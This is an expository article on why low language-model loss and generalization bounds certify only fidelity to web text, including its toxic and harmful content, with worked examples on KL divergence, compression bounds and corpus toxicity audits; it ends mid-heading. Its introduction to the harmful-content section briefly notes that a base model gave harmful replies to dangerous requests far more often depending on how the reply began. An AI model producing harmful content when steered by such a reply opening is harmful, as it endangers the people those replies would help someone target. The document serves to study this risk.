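# Low language-model loss as fidelity to web text, including its harmful content

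## Next-token loss and the distribution it targets

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It can write by picking one piece after another. Developers build such models by training a neural network on an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages. They track progress with log loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the words people wrote. Generalization bounds are theorems that limit how much worse this score can be on new text than on the training text. Low log loss together with a good bound shows that a model stays close to the kind of text in its training data. But that text includes abuse, instructions for crimes and many errors, so a model can stay close to it and still behave in unwanted ways.

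### Tokens, base models and post-training

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a bit of computer code, and each model has a fixed list of them, usually tens of thousands long. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token on that list, given the text so far (the context). Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, give the example of "The food was", after which a model could assign high probability to "delicious", "expensive" or "bland".

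Pretraining, which produces a base model, repeats this exercise over trillions of tokens. At each position, the network outputs its probabilities, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that the actual next token would get a slightly higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

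Outsiders know little about the training text of most commercial models, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, of which 76.1 per cent come from web pages in the Common Crawl archive and most of the rest from academic PDFs and program code. The developers dropped spam and adult sites on a blocklist, removed duplicates, and repeated up to seven times the pages that a quality classifier rated highest. Theorists treat a training corpus like this as a sample from a probability distribution over text, which they call the pretraining distribution. That distribution therefore represents web text after the developer's filtering and reweighting. It is an idealization that makes the mathematics possible, and nobody can write it down.

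A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, as on an exam sheet. Developers therefore add post-training, which is further training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards, to make the model behave as they want. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and the algorithm makes rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. The training stages vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, describes four successive stages after pretraining for Apertus 1.5 and, for Olmo 3, a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

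The line between pretraining and post-training has blurred somewhat. Ettinger and colleagues put about 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" between the two and still count the result as a base model. Roughly 6 per cent of the midtraining mix is instructions with responses, and about 8 per cent more is worked reasoning. These amounts are small next to 5.93 trillion tokens, but a recent base model is no longer trained only on text that people happened to put online.

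### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. Many papers call it cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, 0.693 at probability 0.5, and 4.605 at probability 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

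*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports a loss of 2.40 per token for a model with 1.4 billion weights on held-out text from C4, a filtered web corpus. If the loss is in nats, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 11. Giving equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would produce a loss of 10.4.

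Part of any such figure is unavoidable, because writers could have gone on in more than one way. To separate that part out, take a single context. Let p(w) be the probability that text from the pretraining distribution continues with token w, and q(w) the probability that the model gives to w. The expected log loss is

Σ p(w) log 1/q(w)

Since log 1/q(w) equals log 1/p(w) plus log p(w)/q(w), this is the same as

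Σ p(w) log 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log p(w)/q(w)

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is the extra log loss from predicting with q when the data come from p. It is also called the excess loss because it is the amount by which the loss exceeds the entropy.

KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that log x is at most x − 1 for any positive number x, with equality only at x = 1. Substituting x = q(w)/p(w), multiplying both sides by p(w), and summing over the tokens that can occur in this context makes the left side minus the KL divergence. The right side is the sum of q over those tokens, which is at most 1, minus the sum of p, which is exactly 1. So the KL divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q(w) = p(w) for every token.

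The best possible model in this context is therefore the data distribution itself, and no other model matches its loss. When the loss is averaged over contexts, the best model still matches the data distribution in every context the corpus distribution can produce, as Saunshi and colleagues state. Contexts that never occur there have no weight in the average, so log loss does not constrain the model's probabilities in them. The same result holds for longer text because the excess loss per token is the KL divergence between whole sequences divided by their length, as *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) sets out. Fidelity here means how close a model's next-token probabilities are to those of the pretraining distribution.

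Training moves a real network towards the distribution that minimizes the loss, but the network does not match it exactly. Saunshi and colleagues cite limits of optimization, of data and of what the network can express. They also show that the usual low-dimensional output layer guarantees a match only for certain weighted sums of the probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) add that an exact match would need a prohibitive amount of training data. They also prove that well-trained base models should make some kinds of error even if the corpus contained none.

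How far off are actual models? The loss alone cannot settle it. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that nobody can tell from a corpus and a loss figure how much is entropy and how much is excess; for that one would have to ask people how they might have continued. What researchers have are estimates. One comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, which predicts loss from the number of weights N and of training tokens D:

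loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Arora and Goyal read the constant 1.61 as the entropy but warn that it depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. For ten billion weights and a trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.95, of which only 0.34 is excess over the entropy. Another approach uses the lowest loss of any available model as an upper bound on the entropy; *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gets about 0.71 bits per byte this way. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the entropy cancels when both models run on the same text, so the difference between their expected losses is exactly the difference between their KL divergences.

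### An ordinary reply, an insult or something else

Suppose that in some context, such as a heated forum thread, web text continues with an ordinary reply 60 per cent of the time, an insult 30 per cent and something else 10 per cent. Each continuation is a string of tokens, but it can be treated as a single outcome because the log losses of its tokens add up to the log loss of the string. A faithful model reproduces these proportions, while a polite model almost never produces an insult.

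| | Web text | Faithful model | Polite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Insult | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected log loss (nats) | | 0.898 | 1.682 |

The faithful model's loss, 0.898, is the entropy of the text in this context, and no model can do better. The polite model's loss is higher by 0.784, which is its KL divergence from web text. Most of its loss comes from insults. The actual continuation is an insult 30 per cent of the time, and the polite model gives it a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of 4.605 each time. This contributes 1.38 to its average loss, while ordinary replies contribute only about 0.24 less than they do for the faithful model. A model that used no information about forums and gave each continuation a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.099, well below the polite model's.

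Further pretraining would undo the politeness. For the standard output layer, the slope of the loss with respect to a continuation's score is the model's probability for that continuation minus its true probability. The slope is 0.01 − 0.30 = −0.29 for the insult and 0.89 − 0.60 = +0.29 for the ordinary reply. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the insult's score and lowers the ordinary reply's score by equal amounts. It stops only when the model's probabilities match the proportions in web text.

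The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because it penalizes a model much more for leaving out text that occurs on the web than for adding text that doesn't. If the faithful model gave 1 per cent of its probability to a vile remark that never occurs in this context on the web, and scaled everything else down to fit, the loss would rise by about 0.01 nats. Removing most of the insults raised it by 0.784 nats.

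Excess loss can also reflect misunderstanding, which is what Arora and Goyal use it to measure. They give a persuasive example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any competent reader knows that "they" are the councilmen. If a model, asked who feared violence, splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators, its loss is 0.693 nats on a question whose entropy is zero, so all of that loss is excess. To lower it, the model must learn something about councils and demonstrations. But log loss also counts the polite model's 0.784 nats as excess, although that model may understand the thread perfectly well.

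A model's fidelity to web text doesn't determine how a program uses its probabilities. If the program samples from a faithful model's probabilities, three in ten replies in this context are insults. If it always picks the most likely continuation, it gives an ordinary reply here every time, but it gives abuse every time in a context where most people respond with abuse.

### The argument in numbered steps

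The example makes the point for one context. The general argument runs as follows.

1. Matching the pretraining distribution minimizes expected log loss, and in the contexts that occur there no other set of probabilities does. This is a theorem, with the proof above. It locates the minimum; how near a given network comes is an empirical matter.

2. A generalization bound carries low training loss over to new text from the same source. This too is a theorem, under whatever assumptions the particular bound makes about the data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, divide the loss on new text into the entropy, a shortfall in fitting the training text, and a gap between training text and new text. Bounds concern the gap. Whether the bound for a given model is tight enough to be informative takes a calculation with that model's numbers.

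3. The source contains harmful text. This is empirical, and the amount depends on the corpus, the filter and the definition of harm.

4. The behaviour people want differs from the source. This is partly an empirical claim about what users and developers want and partly a judgement about what they ought to want. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, list falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and poor code among the things that a model learns to imitate and that people would rather it did not produce.

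5. Post-training moves the model away from the pretraining distribution. Developers intend this, but how far the model moves, and on which prompts, only measurement can show.

It follows from steps 1 to 4 that a bound on log loss does not guarantee desired behaviour. To do so, the bound would have to rule out every badly behaved model, but it cannot rule out the faithful model, which has the lowest possible expected loss and insults people in three replies out of ten. A low-loss model may still behave well in most contexts, as it will wherever web text is itself unobjectionable.

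Accurate prediction can conflict with wanted behaviour even when the corpus contains nothing malicious. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found that a base model that predicts well enough to be calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match actual frequencies, must invent some arbitrary facts of the kind that tend to appear only once in its training data. They conclude that such models may need post-training to reduce these inventions. Kalai and colleagues mention the opposite extreme, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, which never states a falsehood but fails to model the distribution of text.

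It also follows from steps 2 and 5 that the bound applies to particular weights and to text from the pretraining source, not to the behavior of the deployed model. Post-training changes the weights, and users supply prompts that need not resemble web documents. The product may also contain parts that no bound on next-token loss describes, such as filters, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes can block harmful inputs or outputs. A low bound for the base model is therefore no evidence that the finished assistant is safe, nor do insults in the base model's training text show that the assistant will insult anyone. The exception is a base model used as it is, which anyone can do with Olmo 3 because its developers released the base weights. In that case the bound does apply to the model in use, at least on text like its training data, and it guarantees that the model resembles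 that text.

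## What a generalization bound on log loss certifies

A developer can measure a model's log loss on its training text, but the loss on new text matters more. A network with billions of weights could in principle memorize its corpus, predict it well and fail on everything else. A generalization bound limits how likely that is for a particular model. The bounds researchers have calculated for real language models rely on compression. If a model predicts a huge corpus well and fits in a file much smaller than the corpus, memorization cannot explain all of its success.

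### From one fixed model to a trained one

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give an elementary proof of the basic theorem. It begins with a model that somebody chose before looking at any data, and with a loss that always lies within a range of width Δ. Draw m documents independently from the source and average the model's loss over them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the probability that the expected loss exceeds this average by t or more. The limit is

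exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and there are 10,000 documents, an excess of 0.02 or more has a probability of at most e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000.

Training, however, chooses the model by looking at the data. Among a vast number of possible models, some will fit the sample by luck, just as one person in a million will probably get twenty heads in a row if they all toss a coin twenty times. The proof deals with this by sharing out the permitted probability of failure, δ, which might be 0.05. Before seeing the data, give each possible model h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1, and let the inequality fail for h with probability P(h)δ. Setting exp(−2mt²/Δ²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives the margin for that model. The probability that at least one model exceeds its margin is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most δ. Mathematicians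 call this last step a union bound. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m]

where L is the expected loss and L̂ is the average loss on the training documents. Since this holds for all the models together, it holds for whichever one training picks.

The weights P(h) make up the prior. The theorem allows any prior that does not depend on the sample, whether or not it expresses anyone's beliefs. But the margin is small only if the trained model has a large weight, so Lotfi and colleagues give larger weights to models that a short computer file can describe. If the trained model compresses to C bits, log 1/P(h) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C.

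The margin depends heavily on how far the model can be compressed. Take a loss range of 20 bits and a corpus of ten million documents. For a model that compresses to a million bits, the margin is 3.7 bits per token. For a model that takes up a billion bits, roughly what 124 million weights need at eight bits each, it is 118 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of 15 bits per token, so the larger model's bound is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information. Raising the confidence level by lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million would barely change either margin.

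### Prediction smoothing

Log loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. The solution is to mix a little uniform guessing into the model. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a small number ε, the smoothed model gives each token the probability

(1 − ε) × (the original model's probability) + ε/V

After smoothing, every token gets a probability of at least ε/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/ε) bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, this ceiling is 21.6 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token. A larger ε lowers the ceiling but raises the ordinary loss, so Lotfi and colleagues try several values and keep the one with the lowest bound.

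Smoothing gives every string of tokens some probability, including every insult and every set of instructions for a crime. The minimum in the example is only about 1 in 3.2 million per token, but the theorem does not cover a model that can never produce a given text.

### From documents to tokens

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used whole documents as their data points because the tokens inside a document depend on one another. This left relatively few data points, so they had to compress the model drastically. They trained the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a web corpus of about nine billion tokens. Training adjusted only a list of at most 200,000 numbers, from which a fixed formula calculated changes to the network.

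The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, below the 15.62 bits of uniform guessing, which made it the first non-vacuous bound for language-model pretraining. But the compressed model it applied to often wrote ungrammatical text and had a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out documents. The same architecture with ordinary training had a held-out loss of only 4.35 bits, but its bound, 70.76 bits, was vacuous.

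Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. At each position in the corpus, they compared the loss on the actual next token with the expected loss on a fresh draw of that token in the same context. Given everything earlier in the text, the difference is zero on average, so the differences form what is called a martingale difference sequence. They need not be independent, just as a gambler in a fair game can raise the stakes after a loss and still expect to gain nothing on average from the next round.

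Azuma's inequality does for such series what Hoeffding's does for independent data. The prior and the union bound then work as before, and the result is

(1/m) Σ E[−log₂ p(Xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) | x₍<ᵢ₎] ≤ −(1/m) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m]

Here m is the number of tokens, x₍<ᵢ₎ is the text before position i, xᵢ is the token that followed it in the corpus, Xᵢ is a fresh draw of the token at that position, and p is the smoothed model's probability. Smoothing can vary by position, so Δ is the root mean square of the loss ranges.

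With so many more data points, ordinary models need only quantization, which rounds each weight to a few bits. The bound for the public version of GPT-2 small is 7.61 bits per token. For LLaMA2-7B, a Meta base model with seven billion weights, the researchers measured loss on the Amber corpus, which contains 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code, encyclopedia articles and academic papers.

| Model | Data points | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
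|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small architecture, drastically compressed | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small architecture, ordinary training | Documents | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, quantized | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, two bits per weight | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |

A loss of 4.28 bits means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 19, compared with 1 in 32,000 for a uniform random guess. One can roughly reconstruct the figure. Seven billion weights at two bits each take up 14 billion bits. With that size and a loss range of 21.6 bits, as in the smoothing example, the square-root term is 1.4 bits. Measuring the training loss on a sample of 10,000 tokens instead of all 1.2 trillion adds about 0.3 bits. The remaining 2.6 bits or so would be the measured training loss, which fits the values of roughly 2.6 to 3.0 bits that Lotfi and colleagues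 plot for the LLaMA models.

Larger models have a lower training loss but worse bounds. The bound is about 4.5 bits for LLaMA2-13B and more than 6 for LLaMA2-70B, because the model's file size grows faster than the loss falls. The chat versions do slightly worse than the base models, as expected after post-training.

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether such a bound could reflect only word frequencies and common phrases by calculating bounds for Markov chains. These simple models predict each token from counts of the few tokens before it. On OpenWebText, the best Markov chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2 small. Using longer sequences made the Markov chains' bounds worse, because the chains had to store many more counts. To achieve its bound, GPT-2 must therefore have learned regularities that extend beyond a few neighbouring words.

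### How much of the bound is slack

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level theorem for models trained with the most efficient split of a fixed computing budget between weights and training tokens, which is about 20 tokens per weight. They divide the loss into three parts. Only the generalization gap (expected loss minus training loss) requires a theorem of this type, because a developer can measure the training loss directly.

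In nats, and with slightly simplified notation, their result is

loss of the compressed model ≤ training loss + C log V + S√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

C, the complexity, is the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens. S, the loss variation, measures how far the loss on each token is from the average loss that the model's probabilities imply. √(2C) accounts for smoothing, and the quantization gap is the rise in training loss from rounding the weights.

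For a typical model with three bits per weight, C is about 1/9. The four terms after the training loss are then 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10 nats, about 1.8 in total. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats. This is nearly twice the training loss but far from vacuous, since uniform guessing has a loss of 11 nats. The older theorem would give a looser bound, because its square-root term alone exceeds 2.5 nats with the same C.

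Very little of this 1.8 nats reflects overfitting. Finzi and colleagues point out that, in practice, the generalization gap tends to be extremely small when a model sees its training text only once or a few times. Most of the 1.8 nats is there because the proof must hold for every model in the class.

If the entropy is about 1.7 nats per token, close to the constant term in the Chinchilla formula, a bound of 3.8 nats allows an average excess loss of up to 2.1 nats per token, or 21 nats over a ten-token reply. The polite model in the previous section's forum example had an excess of only 0.784 nats for a whole reply, so both it and the faithful model satisfy the bound. This would be true even if the entire corpus consisted of heated threads.

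More training text makes the bound tighter. For a model with seven billion weights and six trillion training tokens, about the size of the Olmo 3 corpus, the formula gives a slack of about 0.2 nats per token if the other assumptions stay the same. Half of that slack comes from quantization. The slack would be greater for a corpus with many repeated pages, because repeats are not independent samples from the source. Even if the measured loss equaled the entropy, a slack of 0.2 nats per token would allow 2 nats over ten tokens, which is still more than the polite model needs.

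Finzi and colleagues also argue that larger models should get better bounds. They consider a sender and a receiver with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the corpus one token at a time, using the current model to compress each token, and both then train their models on that token. The total message length is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the length the finished model would need to encode the same corpus gives an upper limit on how much information about the corpus the model can hold.

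They calculated this information for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. It grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, while the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the weights, so the information per training token fell as the models got larger. At the sizes tested, the bound from counting weights was still lower than the bound from this method. This method is projected to give the lower of the two only for models beyond about 20 or 30 billion weights.

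A developer who only wants to know the loss of one finished model can test it on new documents. Because the model is already fixed, the first step of the proof is enough, without a prior or a union bound. For 10,000 new documents and a loss range of 21.6 bits, it gives a margin of about 0.26 bits per token at 95 per cent confidence. Compression bounds are useful mainly for explaining why models with billions of weights do nearly as well on new text as on their training text.

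### Theorems that assume a kind of text

The compression theorems give no information about the entropy of the source or how close a model's loss comes to it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) directly bounds the excess loss, and therefore the KL divergence from the source to the model. This requires detailed assumptions about the source.

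The researchers assume that the probability of each next token is the product of two factors. One depends on the last few tokens in the same way in every document. For example, "Yesterday, the weather was" leads to "nice" or "bad" rather than "cat". The other comes from a hidden function that varies between documents. In a story about friends in a bar, it would raise the probability of "beer" and "wine". Both functions must be smooth, so that similar words have similar effects, and the vectors that represent the words' contextual meanings must be spread almost evenly over a sphere. Every token must have a non-negligible probability, although in real text most tokens have a negligible one. They write that their construction is "not intended as a model to generate text".

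Take n training documents, a vocabulary of W tokens and documents of length T. For a suitable transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that fits the training data as well as possible, the excess loss is at most of the order

W/n + n^(−a) + T^(−b) + W^(−c)

apart from logarithmic factors. The positive exponents a, b and c depend on how smooth the functions are and how many dimensions they have. The W/n term comes from learning the vocabulary, n^(−a) from learning the pattern that all documents share, and T^(−b) from working out the hidden function of the current document. The last term arises because words are separate points and do not fill the sphere. The analysis covers only the prediction of the final token in each document, and its constants are unknown, so it gives no figure for a model such as LLaMA2-7B.

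These assumptions allow the hidden function to describe an abusive thread instead of an evening in a bar. In that case, the T^(−b) term means that the model can identify the abuse better and predict the next insult more accurately as the thread gets longer.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, need much weaker assumptions. They assume that each token depends on only a limited number of earlier ones and that the influence of the sequence's starting point gradually fades. Their bound on the generalization gap grows with the context length, the time this influence takes to fade, and the amount of information the weights contain about the training data. It shrinks as the number and length of the training sequences increase. They ran experiments on simple stories and numerical time series. In the stories, longer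 contexts improved prediction of new text but improved prediction of the training text even more, so the gap widened.

### What the left-hand side covers

The theorem bounds the left-hand side of the token-level inequality, which is a narrower quantity than "the model's loss on new text".

Suppose the corpus contains a forum thread with five replies. The theorem covers the model's prediction of the fifth reply's first word, given the first four replies as they stand, if the source were to supply a word in that position again. It does not cover a different thread. Lotfi and colleagues state that the bound applies to new next tokens in contexts from the training text, not to new contexts. They argue that it is still informative because many contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, have a wide range of possible continuations, which a model could not predict from memory alone. That is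 a good reason to think that the model has learned something general, but the theorem still does not cover a question that a user types into a chatbot. The document-level theorem covers new documents from the same source, though its bounds are much weaker.

The left-hand side is also an average that gives a token in a recipe the same weight as a token in a threat. The average can be low even if the loss is high in a small group of contexts, so a guarantee for harmful prompts would require a separate calculation.

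The fresh token comes from the source, so the bound measures the model's predictions against how such documents continue on the web. For LLaMA2-7B, the source is the Amber corpus. Meta has not published the model's training data, but the theorem holds for any corpus that the prior does not depend on. The bound of 4.28 bits therefore describes how well the model predicts text like Amber's.

The bound of 4.28 bits applies to LLaMA2-7B after rounding to two bits per weight and smoothing, but people may use the model at higher precision. Compression can also change some abilities more than others. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on two sets of number sequences, one following short arithmetic rules and one random, and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. Recall of the random sequences declined much faster. A compressed model may therefore keep the general patterns of its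 training text but lose some of the particular facts.

Finally, the bound covers average loss only over contexts that people wrote. When a model writes a reply, it soon has to continue its own words, and an odd first sentence can lead it into contexts that hardly ever occur in the corpus. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the log loss of natural text may be less relevant than a bound on the difference in quality between a model's own writing and natural text, but their bound on log loss does not imply a bound on that difference.

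### The same proof for a corpus of abuse

None of these proofs depends on what a text means. A token affects the bound only through the probability that the model gave it. Hoeffding's and Azuma's inequalities use the losses and their range. The prior depends on the size of a file, the union bound adds up probabilities, and smoothing treats every token alike.

Suppose we swap the words "love" and "hate" throughout the Amber corpus, and also wherever LLaMA2-7B reads or writes either one. The new model's loss on the new corpus exactly equals the old model's loss on the old corpus. If each word is a single token, describing the swap adds about 30 bits to a file of 14 billion bits. The bound is still 4.28 bits per token, although the new model expresses hatred where the old one expressed love.

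The theorem also applies to a corpus that consists entirely of abusive messages. If a model is trained on messages sampled from a source of abuse, its expected loss will exceed its training loss by no more than the stated margin. A low bound would certify that the model predicts abuse well. In an extreme case, the source repeats a single insult forever. A very short program can predict it almost perfectly, so the training loss and the margin are both close to zero, and the bound is much lower than that of LLaMA2-7B.

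The numerical value of a bound depends on how regular the text in the corpus is. In their document-level work, Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, which destroyed the grammar. The bounds became weaker, but the one on log loss was still better than uniform guessing. In the token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues applied the theorem, with the same proof, to models of antibodies, whose tokens are mainly amino acids and include no kind or cruel words. The best model had a bound of 1.62 bits per token, against 4.86 for guessing uniformly among the 29 tokens.

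The method is not limited to log loss. The basic theorem works for any loss with a fixed range, and both sets of researchers also use it to bound how often a model's most likely token is wrong. If someone defined a score from 0 to 1 for the harm in a model's continuation of a document, the document-level theorem would bound the average score on new documents. But people would first have to decide what counts as harm and build that decision into the score, which a bound on log loss does not require people to do. Lotfi and colleagues note that generalization bounds may fail to capture features of language models such as bias.

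### Does the correlation with other tasks help?

Some evidence suggests that the quantity in the token-level theorem is related to more than next-token prediction. Lotfi and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks and found a correlation of 97.9 per cent. This raises the question of whether a low value, which seems to go with good performance on other tasks, also goes with good behaviour.

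The experiment used four versions of GPT-2, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights. Since nobody can draw fresh tokens from the web's true distribution, the researchers sampled them from LLaMA2-7B, given contexts from the Amber corpus, and measured how well each GPT-2 model predicted them. They compared these losses with published accuracy results, averaged over several tests. The correlation was therefore between accuracy and an estimate of the expected loss, not the bounds. This matters because the bounds get worse as GPT-2 gets larger, rising from 7.61 bits for the smallest model to 10.47 for the 774-million-weight version, while accuracy improves.

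There are also only four models, and they differ mainly in size, so almost any quantity that changes steadily with size will correlate strongly with their accuracy. For example, the logarithm of the number of weights has a correlation of about 97 per cent with the same published accuracy figures.

There are better reasons than this experiment to expect a connection between log loss and ability. Finzi and colleagues observe that performance on most tasks improves steadily as pretraining loss falls. But the accuracy figures in the GPT-2 comparison come from tests in which a model supplies the missing word in a passage, including passages from children's books. These tests measure whether the model can work out what a writer meant, not how it responds when a user insults it or asks for help with a crime. A model that gets better at finding the missing word in a children's story will probably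 also get better at finding it in a threat.

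## Harmful content in web text and in the output of models trained on it

Researchers have audited several web corpora used for pretraining and found harmful text in all of them. Estimates range from 0.6 to almost 18 per cent of documents, mainly because the researchers define and detect harm differently. Results for base models vary even more. One recent model gave harmful replies to either 0.2 or 42.4 per cent of dangerous requests, depending only on how the reply began.

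### Toxic language, harmful instructions and hazardous knowledge

Toxic language consists of insults, slurs, threats and other abuse. Many researchers measure it with Perspective API, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit built to score online comments. Its definition of a toxic comment is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people would probably leave the discussion.

Harmful instructions explain how to harm people, for example by committing fraud, and their tone may be friendly. Hazardous technical knowledge, such as research on dangerous pathogens, has legitimate uses but could also help someone who wanted to cause serious harm. Scientists write this research for other scientists, without abusive language and without suggesting that the reader do anything harmful.

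A tool that detects toxic language will miss much of the other harmful content in web text. For *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled 491 web pages in five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Perspective, a tool that detects toxic language, found only 51 per cent of the pages that the experts considered toxic in this broad sense. None of the categories is for hazardous technical knowledge.

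Some texts are hard to classify under any definition. A news report that quotes a slur contains toxic language, but its purpose is to inform. Mendu and colleagues have a separate class, "topical", for pages like this that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. But the language model they used as a judge missed 39 per cent of the toxic pages about hate and violence, and 27 per cent of the pages it labelled toxic in that category were not toxic. They attribute these errors to pages that only report hateful statements.

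A toxicology textbook contains no abuse and promotes nothing, so a judge who looks at the writer's intent will not flag it as harmful. Doctors need its tables of lethal doses to treat poisoning, but a poisoner could use the same tables. Whether the tables are dangerous depends on the reader's intent, which a label on the document cannot determine.

A villain in a novel may threaten another character for several pages. A tool that scores one passage at a time will rate the threats as toxic, even though someone who reads the whole book may consider the book humane. Language models are also trained on passages, by predicting each next token. To predict the villain's lines well, a model has to learn how people make threats, although it may also learn that such lines occur in fiction.

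Researchers also disagree about how to treat factual pages on harmful subjects. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) recommends rewriting some web text before training, and one of its examples is a short, factual page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. Mendu and colleagues would probably classify the same page as topical, a category they recommend keeping.

The harmful share, written α, is the fraction of the pretraining distribution that is harmful under a stated definition. Audits estimate it by counting documents, whereas log loss and the token-level bounds average over tokens. If toxic pages are shorter than other pages, they make up a smaller share of tokens than of documents. A developer's choices, such as repeating pages in the Olmo 3 corpus, also change α.

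### Toxicity scores for GPT-2's training text and C4

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to score the toxicity of GPT-2's training text and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Each corpus has about eight million documents that people had linked to on Reddit. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a document counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. By this measure, 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training text and 2.1 per cent of those in OpenWebText were toxic.

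The bound of 7.61 bits per token for GPT-2 small is also based on OpenWebText. About 170,000 of the corpus's documents (2.1 per cent) are toxic, and the bound includes the model's loss on all of them.

OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities, yet its corpus had twice the toxic share of OpenWebText. Gehman and colleagues also found that at least 3 per cent of OpenWebText, or 212,000 documents, had appeared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. Among documents that occur in both corpora and come from a news site with a reliability rating, at least 12 per cent were from sites of low or mixed reliability. The toxicity score doesn't capture this problem, because such articles may be false without being rude.

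Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6 per cent of C4 documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity. C4's creators had removed pages that contained any word on a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. This also removed pages that used the words harmlessly, which partly explains the low toxic share.

The estimate depends heavily on the 0.5 threshold, as shown by the shares of C4 that Welbl and colleagues removed at three lower thresholds.

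| Perspective threshold | Share of C4 documents above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 78% |

As an estimate of how much of C4 is toxic, 78 per cent is too high, but 0.6 per cent, the share of documents scoring above 0.5, may be too low. Perspective's developers calibrated the score so that it can be read as a probability. Human raters should judge about a fifth of the comments that score 0.2 to be toxic. If this held for C4 documents, the expected toxic share would equal the average score. Giving every document in the table the lowest score in its range makes that average at least 7.7 per cent, about thirteen times the share above 0.5.

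The likely explanation is that the classifier's calibration fails on C4. The classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, whereas web pages are much longer and usually aren't part of an argument. A score of 0.15 for a page about plumbing probably does not mean that one in seven such pages is toxic. A score of 0.5 has no clear meaning for web pages either, so comparing corpora is safer than relying on any single percentage.

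### Hate speech and sexual content in Common Crawl

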